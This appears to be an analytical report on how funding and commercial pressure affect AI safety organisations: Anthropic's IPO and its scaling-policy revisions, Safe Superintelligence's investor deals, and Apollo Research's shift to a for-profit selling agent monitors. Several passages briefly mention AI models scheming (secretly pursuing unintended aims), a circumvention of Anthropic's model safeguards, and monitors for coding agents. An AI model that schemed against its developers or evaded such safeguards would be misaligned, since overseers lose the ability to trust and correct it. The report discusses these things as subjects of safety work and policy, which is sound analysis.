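Google and Amazon began investing in 2023. They now own 13.4% and 14.6% of Anthropic, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Investment firms then funded larger and larger rounds, ending with $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. In November Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from the public and $26 billion in a private sale. Its banks could also buy extra shares, and Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117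 billion in all after fees.

Sales grew just as fast. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic：嘴上安全，心里生意？* (2026), a Chinese profile of the company, reports that annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $60 billion by September 2026. Businesses supplied about 80% of revenue.

| | Money | Headcount | Safety commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $124 million first round | Seven founders and a small team | No scaling policy yet |
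| 2022 | $580 million, mostly from FTX | – | No scaling policy yet |
| 2023 | Google and Amazon start investing | About 160 in mid-year | Version 1.0: pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2024 | Amazon's total investment reaches $8 billion | – | Version 2.0: pause kept, testing rules loosened |
| 2025 | $13 billion round in September | – | Versions 2.1 and 2.2; stricter safeguards first used |
| January–July 2026 | $30 billion and $65 billion rounds | – | Versions 3.0 to 3.4: pause depends on competitors |
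| November 2026 | $81.3 billion share sale and $26 billion private sale | About 5,300 | Next model delayed; 14-day wait before new models help build others |

### What each version of the policy promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules on which safeguards must be in place before the company trains or releases a model. The board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

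In the first version, Anthropic sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Once a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need the next level of safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels for later.

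Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists past changes to the policy. In October 2024 the company retained its promise not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, and added a threshold for AI that could greatly speed up AI research. It also loosened several rules. It could accumulate six months of improvements to a trained model before fully reassessing it, instead of three. Anthropic said the three-month rule had made teams test often when they should have tested more thoroughly. The company also replaced a fixed safety margin in its tests with informal estimates of how much a model might soon improve.

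In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models that needed the level below. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Later that month it put ASL-3 into effect for the first time. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded one. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic adopted it when the standard was about to become a practical burden.

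The largest change came in February 2026 with version 3.0, which separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The industry list is stricter for the most capable models, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In return, Anthropic took on new duties to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, set public safety goals and grade its own progress, and in some cases consider the views of outside reviewers who see a nearly complete version of the report.

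Anthropic still promises to pause unilaterally, but only in a narrow case. If it is about to build a model that can automate much of AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If he is right, Anthropic will seldom have a large enough lead for the promise to apply.

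Anthropic also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and its own are worse. In other situations, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. If it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that competitors pose similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the report needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

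Anthropic and its critics disagree about how much it gave up when it rewrote its safety policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar promises, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A LessWrong commenter replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that Anthropic staff had never described the policy to them as depending on other companies, and called the change "massive". Even before the rewrite, a commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic probably wouldn't pause. The policy's terms allowed Anthropic to change the rule, but most readers of the 2023 version would have expected the company to pause alone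 if it had to.

Later revisions strengthened oversight in some ways and weakened it in others. In April 2026 Anthropic let the trust demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. In July it required itself to disclose when it removes information from a public report, but reduced the number of employees who see the complete version.

### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

The policy's threshold for automated research is met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing the research. On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest released model had crossed the threshold by itself.

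Under the 2025 rules, Anthropic would have needed stronger safeguards before training or releasing a model that passed a similar threshold. It withdrew that requirement less than nine months before saying it had reached the new threshold. This is stronger evidence of Anthropic loosening a safeguard under pressure than the 2025 security change, because the requirement could have stopped the company's main activity. However, Anthropic publicly announced and explained the rewrite before reaching the threshold. It also disclosed the result just before a share sale, when bad news would have been most expensive, although securities law gave it a strong reason to do so.

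### Did growth cause the changes?

Anthropic has cited its growth as a reason for loosening one rule. Until July 2026, it was supposed to give complete risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. Now it must give them to at least 200 employees, about 4% of the current workforce, and everyone else gets a version with a few details removed. The company said that some information was too sensitive to share so widely, "especially in light of the company's ongoing growth". A company of 160 people can more easily trust everyone with its secrets than one of 5,300. But the change means fewer people can notice if a public report omits something important.

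Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for dropping the unconditional pause, including that its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold and that the US government had become less interested in regulation. It expected some higher safeguards to be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes, the company also cited "heightened competition".

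Competition would have put pressure on a small Anthropic too, so this explanation does not depend on the company's size or its investors. The timing also makes the share sale an unlikely cause. The employee who led the rewrite had argued for it for about a year, since early 2025, and Anthropic did not submit its first confidential draft prospectus until June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes a pattern of the company breaking promises around the time it raised money. But Anthropic raised money so often that almost any change of policy would fall close to a funding round. A better argument is that growth made its earlier promise to pause more expensive to keep. A pause in 2023 would have idled a small team with few customers, while by 2026 it would have interrupted a business with tens of billions of dollars in annual sales. That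 gave Anthropic a stronger motive to drop the promise, but no public document shows that this was the deciding reason.

### Decisions that cost money

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei later said that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months and had turned away companies controlled from China. Four months is a long time to keep a leading model off the general market, but the restriction also brought publicity. Masnick, of the technology site Techdirt, placed it between marketing hype and appropriate caution. Outsiders cannot calculate the net cost without figures for the sales Anthropic lost and the customers it attracted.

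Anthropic also gave up a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. It had asked for a written promise that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and threatened to list Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic* that emails released in court support the company's account that the two sides were arguing over these limits. The contract was worth only about 2% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025, but the threatened listing could have driven away other customers. The dispute was about how a customer would use the model, so it is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would delay building one.

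The November delay is more direct evidence. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's own systems. Amodei said no incident had forced the decision. If so, Anthropic gave up at least six weeks in a close race, although its published rules probably did not require it to.

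There is also evidence that safety staff worked under commercial deadlines. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that in February 2025, days before Anthropic was due to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Amodei received a message that senior safety staff feared that, without the right safeguards, the model could help people make biological weapons. The company was hurrying to keep up with competitors at the time. The warning reached the chief executive, but a company with more time would have wanted to know about such a danger much earlier.

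### The speech and the prospectus

Amodei promised on listing day to take as long as necessary, then made a second promise: "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." He attached no condition about what other companies did.

The prospectus is more cautious. Mowshowitz, who read it closely, concludes that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. The one exception he found was its decision to let outside evaluators work inside the company. He also notes that Anthropic presents using AI to build better AI as central to its business, and warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the company's warnings include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors therefore bought shares in a company that had told them its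 technology might be catastrophic and that it had to keep improving it quickly.

The speech and the prospectus can both be true if Anthropic is confident in its models' safety at every stage, but they conflict if it needs a long delay and its competitors refuse to wait. Anthropic would also decide for itself how much confidence was enough. Experts interviewed for the Associated Press's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) similarly said that its public benefit purpose leaves the company to judge its own success.

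On 30 November Anthropic committed to doing slightly more on its own than the prospectus had suggested. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei thinks the law should require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that the policy would add only 84 days even if six more generations of models separate the present from a loss of control. Amodei calls the policy an experiment and says the wait may grow.

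The Straits Times presents the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of competition and pressure from investors. The shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement, at $98.85 against an offer price of $83. One morning's trading is weak evidence against the prediction that any costly act of caution would make the price fall.

The share sale also made a delay easier to afford. Anthropic had about $131 billion before the sale, by Mowshowitz's count, and expected to keep another $117 billion from it. Contracts, mostly for computing power, require it to pay $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026. At that rate, the combined cash would cover these payments for about three and a half years, not counting revenue or other costs.

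### What employees and suppliers stand to lose

Employees hold an estimated $232 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to NPR, or about $44 million each on average. The typical employee has much less, because early employees, who received shares when they were cheap, raise the average. If a safety delay cut the share price by 5%, staff would lose $11.6 billion on paper. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depended on the share price.

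Owning shares gives staff a reason to want fast releases, but a serious accident could cost them much more than a delay would. Someone who has already sold a few million dollars of shares can also afford to resign in protest. There is no public record of Anthropic's employees opposing a safety decision to protect their shares.

Anthropic's suppliers profit from both its purchases and its share price. The private buyers in November were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC. Five of them sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. They have no vote on ordinary matters, but their contracts can reward expansion. AMD, for example, agreed to invest up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and installed its chips. It has paid half, and the rest becomes available only as Anthropic puts more chips to use, so Anthropic would receive that money later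 if it slowed down.

Zinner cautions that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The best-documented intervention by a supplier led to tighter controls. In June 2026, Amazon told the US government that someone had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, according to Masnick. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic shut off access to both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version for general use. Amazon owned a large part of Anthropic, which lost sales as a result, so its actions do not fit a simple account of investors pushing for release.

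Other investors seem to have had little success directing Amodei. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a report by The Information, describes investors' complaints that he ignored experienced advisers, even during the Pentagon dispute. When a director suggested a publicity campaign about the benefits of AI, Amodei refused because he thought the issue was too serious. These accounts predate the listing, but the founders have since gained more votes.

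### Safety staff and departures

The share of Anthropic's staff who work on safety would be a useful measure, but the public accounts of the listing give only the total of 5,300. Counting safety staff would also require deciding whom to include, because an engineer who stops a model from giving dangerous advice makes the product both safer and easier to sell.

Anthropic published a goal of finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system. This is evidence that safety work continued as the company grew, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

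Coxon, the researcher whose resignation preceded OpenAI's decision to postpone its listing, had joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. The State of AI reports that he thought the safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. He therefore blamed competition more than bad faith or investors. His testimony is valuable because he saw the company from inside, but he was there for less than a year and could not compare it with the much smaller Anthropic of 2023.

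虎嗅网 counted 44 people who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and nine who had moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. Many of the 44 may have preferred Anthropic's approach to safety, but they also joined a company whose shares were rising quickly.

### Should a safety lab compete at the frontier?

Critics say that Anthropic's founders sped up AI development before the company existed. Several of them helped OpenAI build GPT-2 and GPT-3. Four of the seven also co-wrote a 2020 paper showing that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size, which gave other labs a reason to build larger models. The critics argue that by then starting a rival to OpenAI, the founders gave both companies a reason to hurry. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the campaign group Future of Life Institute made a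 similar accusation just before Anthropic's stock market listing, condemning the company for racing towards AI that can improve itself.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies that a careful company can make the whole industry safer through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Other labs can copy its safety research and must match its practices to hire the same people. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become more interested in it. He thinks this works best for the leading company and that Anthropic therefore has to compete. But he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

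The scaling policy gives his argument some support. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version, and California and New York later passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish such frameworks. But Anthropic's influence can also weaken standards, because its retreat from a commitment makes it easier for other labs to retreat too. When Anthropic dropped the unconditional pause, Mowshowitz asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not.

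The two sides also disagree about what would happen if Anthropic stopped. The company argues that less careful developers would set the pace and that it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen. Häggström thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay, whatever its competitors do. If those competitors are only a few months behind, stopping would directly cause only a short delay. The case for stopping therefore depends mostly on whether the shock of a leading lab giving up would persuade governments to restrain the others, which nobody has tested.

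Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely, but his strategy has made stopping harder. To stay at the frontier, Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing power and related buildings and equipment. If it stopped training new models, it could use some of that capacity to run the old ones, but it would still owe the money.

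## Safe Superintelligence: investors but no product

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then changed sides. In June he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. While Anthropic pays for research partly by selling its models, SSI planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. By late November 2026 it had raised about $8 billion and had released no model, product or paper. SSI comes closer than any other lab to testing whether a company can take large investments and avoid commercial pressure by having no customers.

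### How the promise is meant to work

In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence described a lab with "one goal and one product", whose business model would protect safety work from "short-term commercial pressures". Sutskever said he meant "safe like nuclear safety", as opposed to the content moderation that internet companies call trust and safety, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*

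A company with customers has to keep releasing better models, and each release date is a deadline for the people testing the model, as it was for Anthropic's safety staff before Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At SSI, a researcher who finds a problem can work on it for another two months without delaying a launch. Serving customers also takes processors, which OpenAI's Superalignment team found hard to get. SSI can use all its processors for research.

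SSI has also stayed small, with roughly 50 employees, according to *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), an analysis by the forecasting firm FutureSearch. The technical staff report directly to Sutskever, so SSI needs few managers. In 2024 Gross said the founders spent hours checking whether candidates had "good character", CTech reported. SSI has raised about 800 times as much as Conjecture did in 2022, but has only a little over twice as many staff as Conjecture had in 2023. Even if each employee cost $2 million a year, the annual payroll would be $100 million, or just over 1% of the money raised, so nearly all the rest can go on computing.

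SSI is still in the race to build superintelligence, even without a product or customers. Its founding statement commits it to advancing AI's capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, and it would have a reason to hurry if a rival seemed about to build superintelligence first.

### Reconciling the funding totals

| | Amount | Valuation | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global, SV Angel and NFDG |
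| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks ($500 million), Andreessen Horowitz, Lightspeed and others |
| July 2026 | About $5 billion | Not disclosed | Nvidia |

SSI announced the first round itself in its *Updates* (2025), but the valuation came from anonymous sources. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product* describes the second. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reports that Alphabet and Nvidia had invested by then. Nvidia did not disclose the size of its 2026 investment, but Verdict cites a Bloomberg report that it was $5 billion.

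The three rounds add up to $8 billion. CTech's *Nvidia makes major investment in Ilya Sutskever’s $32 billion AI startup* reports a total of more than $3 billion, which excludes Nvidia's new investment. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites the data company PitchBook for a total of more than $7 billion, which is compatible with $8 billion. FutureSearch also found a figure of $14.1 billion, which it considers fabricated. The main uncertainty is the size of Nvidia's investment.

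High valuations let SSI's founders raise this money while selling relatively little of the company. If the published valuations include the new money, investors bought 20% in the first round and 6.25% in the second, leaving the founders and staff with 75%. If Nvidia then invested $5 billion at a valuation of $32 billion before the new money, the founders and staff would still own about 65%. SSI has not disclosed how it divides the votes, but its investors probably cannot outvote the founders and are more likely to have leverage because SSI needs another funding round.

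### No known legal protection for the mission

*Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (Hetzner, 2024) noted that when SSI launched, its founders did not say how investors would earn a return or whether the company would cap profits. In September 2024, Reuters reported that SSI had a "regular for-profit structure", unlike OpenAI (Business Day, 2024). SSI has not announced a public benefit purpose, a trust or an independent board, and its website contains no charter. Its founders may have private safeguards, such as shares with extra votes, but outsiders cannot count on them.

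As far as outsiders can tell, the people who control SSI's board could drop the promise to sell nothing whenever they liked. They could also keep it for a long time, because courts give an ordinary board wide discretion to put research before revenue.

Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025. Sutskever refused, and on 29 June Gross left for Meta's superintelligence lab. If SSI is an ordinary Delaware corporation, its directors were free to reject the offer, but in any sale of control they would have to put price ahead of the buyer's attitude to safety.

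Gross had been chief executive, and Verdict described him as the person in charge of computing power and fundraising. He also helped run NFDG, one of SSI's first investors. Meta hired his partner there, Nat Friedman, as well, according to CTech. Sutskever took over as chief executive and Levy became president.

In *Ilya Sutskever*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) asked why Gross, a co-founder, would leave if SSI was making breakthroughs. Sutskever answered that Gross had "in some sense said yes" to Meta's offer, which gave him a lot of money he could use soon, and that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta. Sutskever had an interest in playing down the loss, but Gross did not lead the research, so his departure is weak evidence of how well it was going. It does show that a competitor can put pressure on a company that has no customers by offering its staff a lot of money. If five researchers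 left a team of 50, it would lose a tenth of its staff.

### Is this investment or philanthropy?

Abram Brown, an editor at The Information, wrote in June 2024 that SSI's founders were "insisting the lack of a plan is the plan". He didn't object to rich people risking their own fortunes on it, but noted that venture capital funds also invest money for public pension funds, which expect the companies they back to have some idea how to make a profit. He hoped SSI's backers would see their money as "a philanthropic donation, not an investment for economic gain".

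The investors have in some ways behaved like donors. They backed a company with no revenue and, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder, had only limited insight into its research in 2025, less than most foundations would ask of a grantee.

Unlike donors, investors get shares. Under the same assumptions as before, the first investors' $1 billion bought 20% of SSI, which the second round diluted to 18.75%. At a valuation of $32 billion, that stake was worth $6 billion on paper, six times what they had invested within about seven months, although SSI had not sold anything. A sale to Meta could have turned that gain into cash. Investors in SSI can profit if someone else will pay more for their shares, even if no one ever builds a safe superintelligence.

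Gross also presented the money as an investment. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Vet Sutskever's Startup Reportedly Raises $1 Billion*, he says the company wanted backers who supported spending "a couple of years" on research and development before bringing its product to market. Those two years ended in September 2026. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a launch. Globes names no source, so this is weak evidence, but the timing fits what Gross had led investors to expect. Sutskever has not explained how SSI will make money. He told Patel that the company was focusing on research and that the answer "will reveal itself".

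### What SSI and Nvidia gave each other

On 27 July 2026, SSI and Nvidia announced a long-term partnership. SSI said Nvidia's investment would allow it to "10x our compute in the next 12 months" because its research had become "worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). SSI will use Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems. It had previously relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*.

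Before investing, Nvidia had "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research (Nvidia, 2026). The two companies will also work together on Nvidia's current and future computing platforms, drawing on SSI's ideas about where AI is heading. Working for a supplier is a much lighter obligation than serving customers, but SSI's founders had promised a team that would focus on superintelligence "and nothing else".

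If SSI's account is right, it expanded only after finding a promising direction, as Omega wanted Conjecture to do. But Nvidia, the only outside company known to have examined the research before the deal, sells the chips that SSI needs to scale it up. Globes expects SSI to spend Nvidia's money on Nvidia's processors, much like the circular spending between cloud companies and AI labs. Nvidia is well qualified to judge whether a method would benefit from a bigger computer, but neither company has said that Nvidia assessed whether the method was safe.

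The deal also makes SSI more expensive to run. If it had been spending $300 million a year on computing, ten times as much computing at the same price would cost $3 billion a year, and Nvidia's $5 billion would last 20 months. The real cost is unknown, and newer chips do more work per dollar, so the money may last longer. But in November 2025 Sutskever thought it would take five to 20 years to develop an AI that could learn as well as a person. On that schedule SSI would probably have to raise more money from investors, perhaps several times, or start selling something. FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) describes $8 billion as an enormous financial runway for SSI, which seems true of a lab that succeeds within two or three years.

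### The August rumour and the no-product policy

Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast in the summer of 2026 that the company would release its first model in August. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had access to a new model that would be the year's most important release. He did not name its maker, but people quickly connected the two claims, according to 机器之心's Chinese report *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). Globes reported speculation that the model could keep learning by updating itself as it read, while today's models stop learning when training ends.

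FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026) records that SSI had still released nothing by 26 November, and that another rumour in October had not led to a release either. FutureSearch gives a 40% chance that SSI will show the public nothing before the end of 2028. Both Baker and Casado work for firms that own part of SSI and could gain from excitement about it. If investors did want a launch in August, the lack of one may mean that the founders can resist such pressure, or only that they had no model ready.

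SSI has not formally abandoned its plan to go straight to superintelligence, but Sutskever has become less committed to it. When Patel asked whether the plan still held, he replied, "Maybe." He said it might change if superintelligence takes a long time, or if people need to see powerful AI in use because they find it hard to imagine. The first reason may be partly financial, since a lab that needs 20 years has to fund itself for that long, while the second concerns safety. Nvidia's new money cannot explain his change of mind, because the interview took place in November 2025, eight months before that deal. FutureSearch's timeline wrongly dates the interview to July 2026.

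Patel made a stronger version of the safety argument, saying that aircraft and the Linux operating system became much more reliable because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. He could not think of a technology that engineers had made safe mostly by thinking about it. If he is right, SSI avoids commercial deadlines but loses a major source of information about what goes wrong. Sutskever replied that SSI would release even a superintelligence gradually, and that the only question was what to release first.

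His reply does not fully answer Patel. After years of private work, SSI's first release could be much more powerful than anything it has tested with the public, and some failures of a superintelligence might be impossible to fix. People do learn about powerful AI from other companies' products in the meantime, but if SSI's method is as different as Sutskever says, those lessons may not apply to it.

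### What outsiders can verify

SSI has announced funding, leadership changes and the Nvidia partnership, but it has published no safety tests and no account of how it would decide that a system was safe. Critics of Conjecture could read its research and debate its quality, but outsiders cannot check whether SSI's research topics changed after it took investors' money.

Sutskever's interview with Patel is the nearest thing SSI has to a public research plan. He suspects that alignment is difficult because today's models generalise unreliably, meaning they often fail to apply what they have learned to new situations. A model might learn human values in training and then misapply them in unfamiliar situations. If SSI could make AI generalise as well as people do, its systems might become both more capable and easier to align. This helps explain why SSI treats safety and capability as one problem.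 It would also make it hard to measure how much of SSI's effort goes to safety, even from its accounts. But the research could instead produce an AI that learns much faster and is no more trustworthy.

Sutskever also wants to build AI that cares about all sentient life, which he thinks may be easier than making it care only about people. Patel objected that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, with humans a small minority. Sutskever conceded that sentience might not be the best criterion. He would also like to limit the power of the strongest systems, but said he was not sure how.

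There is a good safety argument for some of the secrecy. If SSI has found a way to make AI much more capable, publishing it would help less careful developers. Sutskever thinks that even if a release included no technical details, competitors would learn from it that something different was possible and start looking for it. SSI could still show its work to a safety evaluator in confidence, as it did to Nvidia, but it has not announced any such review.

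## Apollo Research and the case for selling safety tools

Apollo Research tests other companies' AI models for deceptive behaviour and trains no frontier models of its own. Apollo wants customers because it thinks companies will pay for safety itself, whereas Safe Superintelligence hopes to escape commercial pressure by having none. On 20 January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), with outside investors and a product to sell.

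Apollo focuses on scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, the organisation tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024, published the first evidence that frontier models can scheme, and ran tests for all the major labs in 2025.

### From grants to investors

When Apollo Research started in 2023, the charity Rethink Priorities was its fiscal sponsor, so Apollo could use the charity's tax status instead of setting up its own. Apollo said at the time that it could make good use of another $4–6 million. Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for start-up costs and later, according to its *Apollo Research general support*, a further $2.2 million. In December 2024, Apollo Research (2024) reported that it had hired five people in six months but still lacked donors who would commit at least $1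 million a year. Its leaders were spending much of their time raising money.

In its announcement, Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its tests and research was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to keep up. It also expected frontier AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it. The earlier trouble with donors was probably a reason too, although Apollo did not list it. Investors probably did not force the change, because Apollo had said publicly since 2023 that it might convert.

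The investment firm 50Y led the first funding round, joined by investors including Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo did not disclose the amount, but said investors had offered more than it took. The money pays for a separate product team, which is building a tool to monitor and control AI agents that write software. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* calls the tool Watcher. Donors still fund part of the governance work and some of the research.

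Apollo's new company bought the intellectual property it wanted from the nonprofit, at a price set by an outside firm. The nonprofit plans to spend its remaining money on related work, such as building up the field of AI testing.

To protect its mission, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI equity by refusing to promise not to criticise the company. He has one of three votes, so he can settle a disagreement between the other two directors but loses if they agree. He would have one of five votes if the board grew to five, and on a board of six, the two mission directors could still lose four to two. In its announcement, Apollo did not explain who appoints or removes mission directors, or whether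 investors could abolish the seats. Apollo said it was still working on further safeguards.

Luthien, another safety start-up that is becoming a PBC, has a similar seat in its charter but has not filled it or set a deadline for doing so. For now, it relies on founders' shares that carry seven votes each. If all other shares carry one vote, Luthien's founders keep a majority until they own less than an eighth of the company. This arrangement protects the mission from investors but not from the founders, while Apollo's mission director can object to either.

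### Hobbhahn's argument for safety products

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, defended the change in a personal essay, *The case for AGI safety products*. He defines an AGI safety product as one that makes advanced AI meaningfully safer and makes a profit. By AGI he means AI that can do safety research projects that would take a human expert six months or more. He is less confident that his argument holds for superintelligence.

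He thinks several kinds of tool could qualify: software that automates the testing of models, monitors for AI agents, interpretability tools, automated attacks to test for a model's weaknesses, and computer security for AI developers. In each case, improving the tool for a customer should also make the most advanced systems safer. If it doesn't, customers will pull the company away from its purpose.

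Hobbhahn's argument depends on today's work remaining useful. He expects AI that can automate AI research to be a scaled-up version of current models, with better memory but the same basic design. If so, a monitor that checks the code an agent writes would still work on a much stronger agent, even if people could no longer read the agent's reasoning. He accepts that anyone who thinks safety mainly needs new theory should reject his case.

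He also needs customers' problems to overlap with catastrophic ones. Companies worry about agents leaking private data, while safety researchers worry about agents that scheme. These problems are mostly different, but access controls that stop a malicious employee also restrict a misaligned AI, and a good monitoring system can be adapted to look for new kinds of failure. Ordinary failures also happen often enough to provide plenty of data for improving the tool.

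Demand should grow as AI improves, because companies will hand more work to agents and need to supervise them. Hobbhahn notes that computer security is about 5–10% of the IT market. If companies spent $1 trillion a year on AI and the same ratio held, safety tools would be a $50–100 billion market. He admits that the market could be much smaller if alignment turns out to be easy, or larger if safety is the main thing that stops companies from using powerful AI.

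Safety research may also soon need far more money. Hobbhahn expects an organisation could usefully spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027. The upper figure is 27 times Apollo's two Open Philanthropy grants combined. He also guesses that venture investors decide faster than foundations.

Hobbhahn argues that even if there is a lot of money in safety, ordinary profit-seeking companies could take years to supply it, and that the people who understand the risks best work at nonprofits and frontier labs. A company that only fixes problems its customers have already had would also be unprepared for an unprecedented catastrophe.

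Other supporters of safety start-ups put more weight on feedback. A research group can spend years on work that impresses foundations but that nobody uses, whereas a company with an unhelpful product finds out within months, when customers do not renew. Selling a tool also spreads it, since a bank can buy a monitor for its AI agents without having an opinion on scheming. Sales feedback is useful, but it only shows whether a product solves a problem that customers have noticed, and a tool that nobody buys might still have prevented a disaster.

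Hobbhahn makes exceptions for theoretical research and most governance work. These have no obvious buyers, so he thinks they belong in nonprofits or in a part of a company that does not need to make money. He suggests that funders pay new teams for a six-month trial, after which the money becomes an investment if the team has found a product and a donation if it hasn't. Founders could then wait to choose a legal form until they know whether they can sell their research.

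### A contract or a study of scheming

A hypothetical ten-person safety group spends $2.5 million a year and has $5 million in the bank. Four of its people are studying how scheming develops during training, which no customer will pay for. A software company offers $1.2 million a year for a tool to monitor its coding agents, but the group would have to move those four people off the study to build it.

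| | Refuse the contract | Accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Study of scheming | Continues | Stops |
| Income per year | None | $1.2 million |
| Cash after 18 months | $1.25 million | $3.05 million |
| How long that cash lasts | 6 months | About 28 months |

These figures are the same whether the $5 million came from a foundation or an investor, but the source affects how the group can raise more money.

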